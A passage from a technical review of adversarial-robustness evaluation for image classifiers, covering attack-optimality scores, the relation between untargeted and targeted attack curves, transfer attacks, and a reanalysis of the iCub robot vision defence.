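| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
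| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 8/255, the unaware attack overstates accuracy by at least 49 points. The aware attack had not converged either, since going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered accuracy by about six points at both 4/255 and 8/255. The figures in the last column are therefore also upper bounds, and the next test should use at least 40 draws.

This affects the paper's main result for this network, an accuracy of 64.17% at 4/255 under an attack with BPDA and EOT. That attack used only five draws. Its BPDA step also skipped the filters when computing the gradient, although the filters are differentiable. Without this approximation, the attack was stronger and lowered accuracy to 56.74%.

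To check for gradient masking, Guesmi and Shafique compared the computed gradients with the actual change in the objective after tiny steps and found close agreement. They also plotted the objective around an input and found it smooth. These checks are good evidence that the gradients are informative, but they do not show whether five draws are enough to estimate them.

### The area under the curve and the Attack Optimality Index

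The checks can expose a bad attack, but they do not measure how far a decent one falls short of the best. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a score for this gap. It runs every attack with the same limit on forward and backward passes through the network, because new attacks had often beaten older ones under unequal conditions.

The score starts from the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues write it as

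AUREC = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_min,

where ρ(ε) is the accuracy that the attack leaves at budget ε. To find ε_min, the tester first takes the smallest distance that any attack in a chosen pool found for each input. The curve from these distances is called the attack frontier, and ε_min is the budget at which it reaches zero.

The area has a simple meaning. Each of the N inputs adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to its distance, so the area equals the average distance, with any distance beyond ε_min cut to ε_min. As Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it can't be compared fairly across models that start at different heights. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) corrects for this:

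AOI = (ρ(0) × ε_min − AUREC of the attack) / (ρ(0) × ε_min − AUREC of the frontier).

The product ρ(0) × ε_min is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded and accuracy stayed at its clean value. The index is therefore the area this attack removes divided by the area the whole pool removes. It is 0 for an attack that never succeeds within the range and 1 for an attack that matches the frontier everywhere.

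Suppose the pool consists of two attacks, A and B, which find these distances for ten inputs.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Attack B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Frontier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The frontier reaches zero at a budget of 5. With distances capped at 5, the average is 2.6 for A, 2.6 for B and 2.3 for the frontier. Clean accuracy is 90%, so an attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Both attacks have an index of (4.5 − 2.6)/(4.5 − 2.3) = 0.86. Their combined index is 1 because they do better on different inputs.

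AttackBench averages the index over several models to rank attacks. Cinà and colleagues report on 102 attacks and nine networks. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART. They attribute such differences between libraries to details like the number of restarts or the choice of objective. A tester who used the ART version would have drawn a much higher curve for the same model and might have attributed the difference to the model's robustness.

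### Attack ensembles compared with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles (combinations of minimum-norm attacks) using the average index on 17 models. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13 models. AutoAttack's average index is calculated here from its scores on the individual models.

| Norm | Average AOI, AutoAttack | Average AOI, ensemble | Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | Ensemble at least as good at the customary budget | Ensemble's average accuracy at that budget, relative to AutoAttack |
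|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack is clearest under ℓ2. For one ImageNet model at the customary budget, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble left 15.5%, so a benchmark that relied on AutoAttack would have overstated this model's robustness by nearly five points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 models at the customary budget, but never by more than 0.9 points. AutoAttack can also need far fewer queries at a single budget, because it stops attacking an input once it has fooled the model. On the weakest model under ℓ∞, it needed only 192 queries per input.

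Neither comparison is entirely fair. Scionis and colleagues note that the one at the usual budget favours AutoAttack, which works at a fixed budget, while they chose their ensembles to do well over the whole curve. The comparison over the whole curve favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues selected them to maximise the index that the table reports, and the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks. Testing on new models guards against ensembles that suit only the first 17, but the ensembles still have the advantage of being scored against their own pool. Drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's ten points also makes it look too weak wherever the true curve is flattening out.

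Under ℓ0, where AutoAttack offers no comparison, the ensembles scored between 98.1% and 99.8%. These scores are relative to the attacks in the pool, so they don't show that the ensembles come within 2% of a perfect attack. If every attack in the pool misses the same errors, all of them can have a high index, and adding a better attack later would lower their scores.

This matters most for defences that mask gradients. Scionis and colleagues include only white-box, gradient-based attacks in their pool, and they acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate such defences. An index of 99% on a masked model could mean only that one attack hampered by the masking did almost as well as a group of attacks hampered in the same way. Gradient-free attacks could join the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each input, but the researchers would first have to decide how to count those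 attacks' queries.

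## Reading the untargeted and targeted curves together

A targeted attack that succeeds also makes the classifier wrong, so the two curves for one model constrain each other. This is easiest to see if the tester plots the untargeted error rate (100% minus the accuracy under the untargeted attack) next to the target-class rate, so that both curves rise with the budget.

### The order of the curves

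Suppose an ideal attack finds a successful change whenever one exists within the budget. Take an input that does not belong to the target class. If some permitted change makes the classifier output the target class, the same change causes an error, so the ideal untargeted attack succeeds on this input too. Conversely, if some permitted change causes an error, the classifier must output a particular wrong class, and the ideal targeted attack on that class succeeds. Let E(ε) be the untargeted error rate at budget ε, and Tₖ(ε) the target-class rate when class k is the target. With m classes, averaging over the inputs gives

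Tₖ(ε) ≤ E(ε) ≤ T₁(ε) + T₂(ε) + … + Tₘ(ε).

The sum on the right can exceed 100%, because it counts an input once for every class that the attacker can reach.

The inequality on the left holds only if both rates use the same eligible inputs. Suppose a test has 100 images from each of ten classes. The classifier always labels images of class k correctly, even under attack, but the attacker can make it label the other 900 images as k. The target-class rate over those 900 images is 100%, while the error rate over all 1,000 is 90%. The rates differ only because their denominators differ, and over the 900 eligible images both are 100%.

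If each input has its own random target, the expected target-class rate is an average over the wrong classes. With ten classes, it lies between E/9 and E, where E is the untargeted error rate, because any input that the attacker can get misclassified can be moved into at least one of its nine wrong classes. An untargeted error rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any random-target rate from 10% to 90%. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the lower limit drops to 0.09%.

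Real attacks can break these rules, and each violation points to a fault in an attack. If the target-class rate is higher than the untargeted error rate on the same inputs, the untargeted attack missed errors that the targeted attack found, and the tester should count those targeted successes as untargeted errors. If the untargeted error rate is higher than the sum of the target-class rates over all targets, at least one targeted attack missed a success, and the tester can count each untargeted error as a success for the class the model predicted. As with other pairs of attacks, comparing results input by input is best, though two weak attacks can still satisfy the rules on every input.

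Untargeted and targeted success rates with different denominators, such as those of Dong and colleagues, can look inconsistent when they are not. If clean accuracy is 50%, an untargeted success rate of 50% among the initially correct inputs means an overall error rate of 75%, so a targeted success rate of 70% among all inputs is possible.

A real violation appears in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks. It tests the untargeted and targeted versions of DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image before computing gradients, on the same 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. On the network used to prepare the images, the untargeted version caused errors on 92.6% of them, while the targeted version reached the chosen class on 100%. The untargeted version therefore failed on at least 74 images where the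 targeted version succeeded. A likely cause is that the benchmark allows ten iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

### Distances to each class in a linear classifier

A linear classifier's scores change at a constant rate as the input changes, so the geometry is easy to work out. Suppose an input has two values, and the attacker changes them by a and b. The scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 are then 5, 3 + 2a and 1 + 2b. Without an attack, the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the classifier correctly outputs class 1.

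Class 2 ties with class 1 when 3 + 2a = 5, or a = 1. Changing b does not raise class 2's score, so the shortest change is (1, 0), with an ℓ2 size of 1. Class 3 ties with class 1 when 1 + 2b = 5, so its shortest change is (0, 2), with a size of 2. A slightly larger change breaks the tie in each case. The untargeted distance is the smaller of the two, 1, while an attacker who wants class 3 needs a change twice as large.

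With a budget of 1.5, the attacker can make the classifier output class 2 but not class 3. An attack targeting class 3 would move the input to (0, 1.5), where the scores are 5, 3 and 4, and the classifier is still right. Accuracy under that targeted attack would therefore include this input as correctly classified, even though an untargeted attack with the same budget makes the classifier get it wrong.

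The distance to each class is its score gap divided by the rate at which a change can close the gap, which gives 2/2 = 1 for class 2 and 4/2 = 2 for class 3. If the score of class 3 were 1 + 8b instead, its distance would be 4/8 = 0.5, and it would be the nearest class despite having the lowest score. The original scores alone don't show which target is easiest. In a neural network the rates vary from point to point, so the formula is only a local approximation.

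If the target class is twice as far away as the nearest wrong class for every input, the target-class curve is the untargeted error curve stretched to twice its width. On a logarithmic budget axis, this stretch becomes a constant shift.

### The vertical and horizontal gaps

The following invented figures describe ideal attacks on one model.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
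| Untargeted error rate | 5% | 35% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Target-class rate | 0% | 10% | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Vertical gap, in points | 5 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 5 |

The vertical gap is the difference between the curves at one budget. At 4/255 it is 35 points, so on 35% of the inputs the attacker can force an error but cannot steer it to the chosen class. The gap is small at both ends because the attacker can do almost nothing at zero budget and almost anything at 16/255. A small gap therefore shows that steering the error takes little extra budget only where the curves are well away from 0% and 100%.

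The horizontal gap is the extra budget the attacker needs to reach the same rate with a chosen class. The untargeted attack reaches 70% at 4/255 and the targeted attack at 8/255, so choosing the class takes an extra 4/255, which doubles the budget. The targeted attack also needs twice the budget at 35% and at 95%, although the vertical gap changes a great deal over that range. The horizontal gap is therefore the better measure of how hard it is to control the output class, while the vertical gap is more useful when the tester already knows the attacker's budget.

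The area under an accuracy curve equals the average distance. Similarly, the area between the two curves equals the average extra change a targeted attack needs compared with an untargeted one, provided the axis extends until both curves reach 100%. In the earlier example with ten inputs, this average is 4.8 − 2.7 = 2.1 units.

Real attacks can make either gap too large or too small. A weak targeted attack widens the gap and makes controlling the predicted class look harder than it is, while a weak untargeted attack narrows the gap.

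### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, each sort images into ten classes, and a tester runs the same targeted attack on both, with a random target for each image. Both are 20% accurate under attack.

| Result of the targeted attack | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 20% | 20% |
| Target class | 15% | 75% |
| Other wrong classes | 65% | 5% |
| Target share of errors | 19% | 94% |

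An accuracy curve would show the same value for P and Q at this budget, but the attacker has far more control over Q. If the errors were spread at random, 11% of them, or about 9% of all images, would fall in the target class. P's 19% is not far above that 11%. With 1,000 images, 800 of them errors, the margin of error around 11% is about two points, so the attack does steer P slightly. With 50 images, the margin would be about ten points, so P's result could be chance.

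For a single fixed target, the 11% baseline can be badly wrong, and a better baseline is the share of the untargeted attack's errors that land in the target class.

For someone trying to log in as a particular user, Q is five times as easy to fool as P. For someone who only wants to avoid recognition, the table gives just a lower limit. An ideal untargeted attack would cause errors on at least 80% of the images for each classifier, but it might reach 82% for one and 100% for the other. The choice of curve depends on the harm:

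| Harm | Curve to read |
|---|---|
| A wanted person escapes recognition | Untargeted error rate |
| A legitimate user cannot log in | Untargeted error rate |
| A stranger passes as one particular user | Target-class rate for that user |
| A stranger passes as any of several authorised users | Rate for the whole group |
| Malware passes a detector with two classes | Either, because the only wrong answer is "harmless" |

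The group in the fourth row needs its own attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any authorised user. With an ideal attack, the group rate is at least the highest rate for any single member, and it cannot exceed the sum of the members' rates or the untargeted error rate. If there are three authorised users and the attack targeting each one succeeds on 20% of the photographs, the group rate lies between 20% and 60%, depending on how much the three sets of photographs overlap.

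### The cost of control at different image sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how the horizontal gap changes with image size on real images. Studies that compare small and large images usually compare different datasets as well. To avoid this, the team shrank the same high-resolution pictures to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 synthetic images that the classifier must trace to one of ten image generators.

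For each dataset and size, they trained 16 models, one for each combination of four network designs and four regimes (ordinary training, training on attacked images, JPEG compression and denoising), for a total of 192. They attacked every model with a white-box search under ℓ2 that stops at the first success, which approximates the smallest change needed to fool the model on each image. For the comparison with targeted attacks, they kept only the model that best withstood the untargeted attack at each size.

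The researchers ran a separate targeted attack for every class. The 15 curves for VegSeed have similar shapes but lie at different positions along the budget axis, so some targets need much larger changes than others. All the curves move left as the images get larger. The full set of source and target pairs shows the same pattern, and the researchers found no pair for which the attack was infeasible in practice.

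Their main table gives the mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeed. Mean squared error grows with the square of distance, so the following table shows the square root of each targeted-to-untargeted ratio. A value of 2 means that the targeted attack needed a change twice as large as the untargeted one.

| Dataset | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
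| VegSeed | Hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food-30 | Average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

In every case, forcing a chosen class took only moderately more change to the input than causing any error. An average target required between 1.5 and 2 times the change, and the hardest required at most about 2.5 times.

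The evidence that control gets easier as images get larger is weaker. It is strongest for Food-30, where the same network design with the same defence was the most robust at every size, and the average ratio fell steadily from 1.89 to 1.62. For ResynthDB, the ratio fell and then rose again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations, since the changes are extremely small. But the most robust model also changed. At 400 × 400, it was one that compresses each image and shrinks it to 224 × 224 before classifying it, so the network never received the larger image.

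They also report that the absolute gap shrinks with image size on all three datasets, but this depends on the unit. On Food-30, the typical change per colour value fell from 4.5 to 1.9 brightness steps for the untargeted attack and from 8.5 to 3.1 for the targeted one, so the gap shrank from 4.0 steps to 1.2. The same gap grew from 1.7 to 3.2 when measured as total ℓ2 distance, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The ratio of the targeted change to the untargeted one is the same in either unit, so it is safer to quote.

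Two differences between the attacks also affect the ratios. The researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one, which may make forcing a chosen class look harder than it is. The attacks also used slightly different inputs, because the targeted pool includes images the model already assigned to a wrong class other than the target.

### Why the cost of control might vanish

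Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem that predicts a falling ratio. It treats an image with n values as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and makes two assumptions:

- The classifier assigns every class a region that fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, where V₀ does not depend on n.
- The probability density of the images in class i never exceeds a limit Uᵢ. To be useful for large n, the theorem also needs this limit not to grow too fast with n.

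Then, for an image of class i and any target, with a probability of at least 1 − Uᵢe^(−πnγ), either the classifier already outputs the target or a change with a mean squared error of at most γ′ makes it do so. As n grows, γ′ approaches γ, the distortion that gives a similar guarantee for untargeted attacks.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional cubes: if a set fills at least half of the cube, almost every other point is close to it. The points further than r from the set fill at most e^(−πr²) of the cube. For an untargeted attack, the set is everything outside the region of the true class, which normally fills more than half. The region of a single target class may be much smaller, so the proof proceeds in two steps:

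1. Widen the target region by r₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π), which is enough to make it fill at least half of the cube.
2. Widen it again by r = √(nγ), which covers nearly all the rest.

Controlling the outcome requires an extra distance r₀. This distance stays the same as n grows, while r grows with √n, so r₀/r approaches zero. If V₀ is 0.1 and γ is 0.0001, r₀ is 0.86. For 64 × 64 colour images, r is 1.11, so control adds 77% to the distance. For 400 × 400 images, r is 6.93, and control adds 12%.

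Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem compares only upper limits on the targeted and untargeted distances. The smallest change that causes an error may be far below its limit, in which case the true ratio between the two distances could still be large.

The researchers tested the density assumption themselves, and their results contradict it. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box that contains all its images and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. If λ stays above zero as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for 32 × 32 images to 2.91 for 96 × 96 images, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially. Because all the images of a class fit into this volume, their density must be at least e^(λn) somewhere, and the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − e^(n(λ − πγ)) or less. With γ at 0.0001, πγ is about 0.0003, while the smallest λ for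 any class they list is 0.66. The guaranteed probability is therefore a huge negative number, which gives no information about real images.

The volume estimates are rough. A box in n dimensions needs more than n images, so the researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. These copies may fill less space than 30,000 genuine photographs would. Still, λ would have to be about two thousand times smaller before the guarantee could be meaningful.

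Their finding also weakens the case for the assumption about V₀. They argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube. But if real images occupy only a tiny part of the cube, a classifier can be accurate on all of them and still assign nearly everything else, which looks like random noise, to one or two classes. The measured ratios therefore rest on the experiments alone. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images or the networks.

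### Errors transfer more easily than chosen labels

Those ratios describe white-box attacks. In transfer attacks, control has usually been much harder to achieve.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave an early demonstration in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 images that five ImageNet networks all classified correctly and hand-picked a target class for each, far in meaning from the true one. They then altered the images using one network and tested them on the other four. Untargeted attacks caused errors on 61% to 95% of the images, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted attacks reached the chosen class on 100% of the images on their own network but on no more than 4% on any other. The vertical gap was at least 60 points for every pair, with a typical change of about 23 brightness steps in both attacks.

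To find out why, they mapped the classes that each network predicted on a plane through one image. The boundary of the correct class was in nearly the same place for all five networks, but far from the original image the networks predicted different classes. A change that crosses this boundary therefore makes every network wrong, but not in the same way. When they used four networks at once to compute the changes, the fifth predicted the chosen label on 11% to 46% of the images, although this took larger changes of about 30 steps. They also sent such images to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. By their own judgement, 76% received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 18% received a label close to the target.

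Newer attacks transfer errors far better, but the gap remains for many of them. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared seven attacks on a ResNet-50 network and tested them on three other designs, using 500 images that all the models classified correctly. The strongest attack, OPS, computes its gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image.

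| Budget (ℓ∞) | OPS, untargeted errors | OPS, target class |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| 16/255 | 71.9% | 11.7% |

The targeted attack at 16/255 succeeded less often than the untargeted attack at 4/255. The horizontal gap at that level is therefore more than a factor of four, compared with 1.5 to 2 in the white-box tests on other models under ℓ2.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat targeted transfer as a stricter test, because a large change may lower accuracy just by damaging the image, and such damage would not produce a chosen label. This concern is reasonable, but damage cannot explain all the errors. Ordinary PGD with the same budget of 16/255 caused errors on only 6.2% of the images, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found that random noise transferred much worse than their attacks. Some targeted rates are also low because the attack often failed even on the network it was prepared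 on, where two of the seven attacks, AWT and BFA, reached the target on only 13.6% and 27.0% of the images.

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues suggests that a better or longer search can close much of the gap. The averages below are calculated from their per-model results for seven undefended networks that the attacker did not use. All attacks were prepared on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255.

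| Attack | Untargeted errors | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| STM | 79% | 15% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| OPS | 96% | 24% |
| L2T | 85% | 78% |

L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. On networks it had never used, it got 78% of the images classified as the chosen class, and the vertical gap between its two curves was only about eight points. Of the five attacks, OPS was the best at causing errors but fourth at producing a chosen label, so the ranking of attacks depends on the goal.

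The eight-point gap is probably too small, because the targeted runs had 30 times as many iterations. On a network called Visformer, the targeted version of L2T reached the target on 93.6% of the images, while the untargeted version caused errors on only 88.0%. Neither search could use Visformer's gradients, so even a perfect search on the substitute would not guarantee an untargeted success rate at least as high as the targeted one. But an attacker who wanted any error could have done better by using the targeted images. A fair comparison would give both versions 300 iterations.

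Defences widen the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates again. On a network trained on attacked images, L2T caused errors on 48.6% of the images but produced the chosen label on 0.2%. Many of those errors may be mistakes the network would make without an attack, since the benchmark counts every wrong answer and the weak attack I-FGSM scored 39.7% on the same network. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks have limited effect on defended models, but OPS is an exception in their results, moving 45.2% of the images into the target class on this network.

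### Errors between near-identical classes

On ImageNet, part of the gap between the curves comes from similar classes and has little to do with control over the predicted label. The dataset has labels for 130 breeds of dog, as *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) points out, so an untargeted attack can succeed by turning one terrier into another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that many of the errors in untargeted transfer attacks were plausible confusions of this kind. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also reports many errors between classes with similar meanings. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020), however, describes images whose new label was far from the old one in meaning, although the two classes shared visual patterns.

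A random target class is usually less similar to the true class than the one an untargeted attack reaches. For a picture of a dog, only 129 of the 999 wrong classes, or 13%, are other breeds. The untargeted attack can end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, while the targeted attack usually has to get the picture classified as something other than a dog. The gap between the curves therefore combines the difficulty of reaching a chosen class with the difficulty of causing a serious error. Hand-picked distant targets, such as those of Liu, Chen and colleagues, increase the second difficulty.

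*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* sorts a thousand labels into 11 groups and prevents the attack from choosing a label in the same group as the original. The tester can plot how often such an attack succeeds at each budget as a third curve. With ideal attacks on the same inputs, this curve cannot lie above the untargeted error curve or below the target-class curve for any target outside the original label's group.

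Sorting an existing untargeted attack's errors into groups is quicker than running an attack aimed outside the group, but it gives only a lower limit on that attack's success rate. Suppose an untargeted attack makes the classifier mislabel 90% of dog pictures, 60% as other breeds and 30% as things that are not dogs. An attack aimed at non-dog classes might succeed on 70% rather than 30%, because the untargeted search could stop at the nearest breed.

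The groups should reflect the consequences of a mistake more than how the objects look. Two speed limit signs look almost the same, but a car that confuses them may drive at the wrong speed, so a group containing all speed limits would hide errors that matter.

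## The iCub robot evaluation, read step by step

In 2017, Melis and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted attacks on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid research robot, and plotted the results for three classifiers. One curve rises under attack, and the plots don't show whether the targeted attack reached its target.

### The vision system and the three classifiers

A human teacher shows the robot an object and names it. The software crops the camera image to 128 × 128 pixels around the object, or 49,152 colour values. A neural network already trained on ImageNet turns the crop into 4,096 numbers, called features, at its second-to-last layer. A much smaller classifier then uses these features to name the object. When the teacher corrects a mistake or introduces a new object, the system retrains only the small classifier, because retraining the whole network would take more computing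 power and energy than the robot has.

The full dataset contains 28 objects of seven kinds, such as cups and plates, with four objects of each kind. Telling one cup from another is very hard for the robot, so Melis and colleagues also used a reduced set with one object of each kind. Each object has 100 test images, so the full test set has 2,800 images and the reduced set has 700. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error for a single run is about ±2 percentage points on the full set and ±4 on the reduced set.

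All three classifiers are support vector machines (SVMs), which learn a boundary between two groups of examples. Each classifier contains one detector per object, trained to separate that object from all the others, and the detector with the highest score determines the answer.

| Classifier | How a detector computes its score | When it answers |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | weighted sum of the features | always |
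| SVM-RBF | closeness to selected training images | always |
| SVM-adv | the same as SVM-RBF | only if the highest score is above zero |

RBF stands for "radial basis function", a function whose value shrinks with distance. Suppose each detector has one reference image and computes the score 2e^(−d²) − 0.5, where d is the input image's distance from that reference in feature space. The score is 1.5 at a distance of 0, 0.24 at 1 and −0.46 at 2. If an image is at a distance of 2 from the cup reference and further from all the others, all its scores are negative. SVM-RBF still classifies it as a cup, because −0.46 is the highest score, but SVM-adv rejects it.

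### Reading the curves

The top three of the six plots show accuracy under the targeted attack, and the bottom three show accuracy under the untargeted attack. From left to right, the columns show the 28 objects, the seven objects, and the seven objects again with a stricter rejection threshold. Each targeted curve is an average over several repetitions, each with a different target object and a different split into training and test images.

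The horizontal axis shows the ℓ2 budget on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, so the numbers look much larger than the customary ImageNet budget of 3.0. Biggio and Roli note that the changes become barely visible only above 150 to 200. Dividing these budgets by √49,152, or about 222, gives a typical change of 0.7 to 0.9 brightness steps per colour value. That is less than half the typical change under the ImageNet budget.

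SVM and SVM-RBF lose accuracy at a similar rate. SVM-RBF's more complex boundary gives little protection, as one would expect if the weakness lies in the features both classifiers share.

SVM-adv loses accuracy more slowly in most of the plots, and at small budgets its accuracy even rises. Melis and colleagues say it strongly improves security in most cases. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, are more cautious a year later and describe the rejection as effective only against small changes.

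### Why accuracy rises at first

Melis and colleagues give an explanation for the rise that they call plausible. A slight change to an image moves its features into a region with hardly any training data, where every score is negative, so SVM-adv rejects the image, which they call a blind-spot example. A larger change moves the features into a region full of training images of another object. There the small classifier can no longer distinguish the attacked image from a genuine one, so it accepts the image and misclassifies it.

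Later measurements support the first part of this account. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* plots the rejection rate for the same defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the rate rises with the budget as long as the changes are small.

But the drift into blind spots explains only part of the rise. The group counts a rejection as an error only when there is no attack, so an image that was classified correctly before the attack and is now rejected leaves the accuracy unchanged. The invented figures below, for 100 images, show where a rise can come from.

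| Outcome | No attack | Small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Correct object | 80 | 65 |
| Rejected | 8 | 27 |
| Wrong object | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy under the group's rule | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy if rejections always count as correct | 88% | 92% |

Eight of the 12 points come from images that the classifier rejected all along and that are now scored differently. The other four come from images that the classifier misclassified before and now rejects. The 15 correctly classified images that moved into a blind spot add no points.

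The attacker would have done better to leave those four images alone, since the classifier was already wrong about them. If rejections always counted as correct, a perfect attack could never raise accuracy above its starting value, here 88%, so any rise above that value shows a flaw in the attack. This flaw can raise accuracy more on the set of 28 objects, because the robot makes more mistakes there without an attack.

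### The cost of a stricter threshold

For the right-hand plots, Melis and colleagues raised the threshold so that each detector missed about 5% more of its own object's images, measured on separate validation data. Accuracy under attack improved considerably, but the classifier rejected more genuine images.

Some of that improvement comes automatically from rejecting inputs. A classifier that rejected everything would score 100% under every attack and 0% without one, so the gain under attack has to be weighed against the loss at zero budget. For the iCub, the loss may be acceptable because the robot can ask its teacher to name a rejected object, which a robot working alone could not do.

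### How far the features move

To find out why small changes to an image have such large effects, Melis and colleagues changed each training image by an ℓ2 distance of 10 and measured how far its features moved. Spread evenly, this change is only 0.045 steps per colour value on the same brightness scale, so rounding to whole steps would erase it.

| Type of change | Average movement of the features | Standard deviation |
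|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial noise | 2.386 | 0.386 |

The adversarial change moved the features about 108 times as far as random noise of the same size did. Melis and colleagues conclude that the network violates the smoothness assumption behind most learning methods, that similar inputs should have similar features.

The ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Random noise spreads over 49,152 directions, and the network may be sensitive to only a few of them. Even if the features were a linear function of a single direction, a change along that direction would move them about 222 times as far as typical random noise of the same size. It matters more whether a movement of 2.386 is enough to reach the features of another object, but Melis and colleagues do not report the typical distance between objects in feature space, which is needed to judge this.

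The accuracy curves are better evidence of a problem in the features, since they show the classifiers failing at budgets where people hardly notice the change. The SVM-adv defence cannot fix a problem in the features because it changes only the small classifier. Once an attacked image has the same features as a genuine cup, no threshold can separate the two. Biggio and Roli conclude that the only remedy is to retrain or redesign the deeper layers of the network, which the robot cannot retrain for itself.

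### The missing target-class curve

Both rows of plots show accuracy, so the top row does not show how often the robot names the object the attacker chose. The paper's only direct evidence on that point is a few example images in which the system mistakes a laundry detergent for a particular cup. In one of them, Melis and colleagues simulated a sticker, rather than making a physical one, by changing only the pixels of the detergent's label.

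A target-class curve would show how much control the attacker has and test the explanation of the rise. If small changes move images into blind spots and larger ones move them to the target class, the target-class rate for SVM-adv should stay low while rejections increase, then climb as rejections decrease. If many of the errors went to a third object instead, the attack would be moving images out of the blind spots but not to the target.

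With 28 objects, it would help to draw two such curves, one for targets of the same kind as the original object and one for targets of a different kind. For any cup, three of the 27 wrong answers are other cups, and these are probably the easiest to reach, as other breeds are for a picture of a dog in ImageNet. Separate curves would show whether an attacker can make the robot confuse a cup with a detergent or only with another cup.

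A target-class curve would have to leave out images of the target object. If the existing accuracy curves include these images and the classifier recognises them, accuracy cannot fall below about 14% with seven objects or 4% with 28. Melis and colleagues do not say whether they removed these images.

### What the attack takes into account

The attacker in this study has full access to the classifier's scores and gradients, but the attack's objective does not include the rejection rule. It maximises the gap between the target class's score and the next-highest score, even if both are negative.

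Suppose the search can reach two altered images. In the first, the target scores −0.2 and the best other object −2.0, a gap of 1.8. In the second, they score 0.5 and 0.1, a gap of 0.4. The attack selects the first image because its gap is larger, but SVM-adv rejects that image, and the second would have succeeded. Treating rejection as another competing class with a constant score of zero would solve this. The first gap would become −0.2 and the second would stay at 0.4, so the attack would select the second image.

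The objective therefore suits SVM and SVM-RBF, which always assign a class, better than it suits SVM-adv. This mismatch may explain some of SVM-adv's advantage in the plots, especially at small budgets, where many attacked images end up in blind spots.

The group's later papers use an attack called "defence-aware". Despite the name, its objective is the same as the untargeted objective of 2017, because it leaves out the rejection class. The main improvement is in the search, which tries a range of step sizes at every iteration and so escapes flat regions more easily.

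An attacker who does not know about the defence can produce an even more misleading curve. In *FADER*, such attacks on MNIST made accuracy rise a second time at the largest budgets. The images had moved through the wrong class's region to points far from all training data, where the defence rejected them again.

### Later tests of the defence

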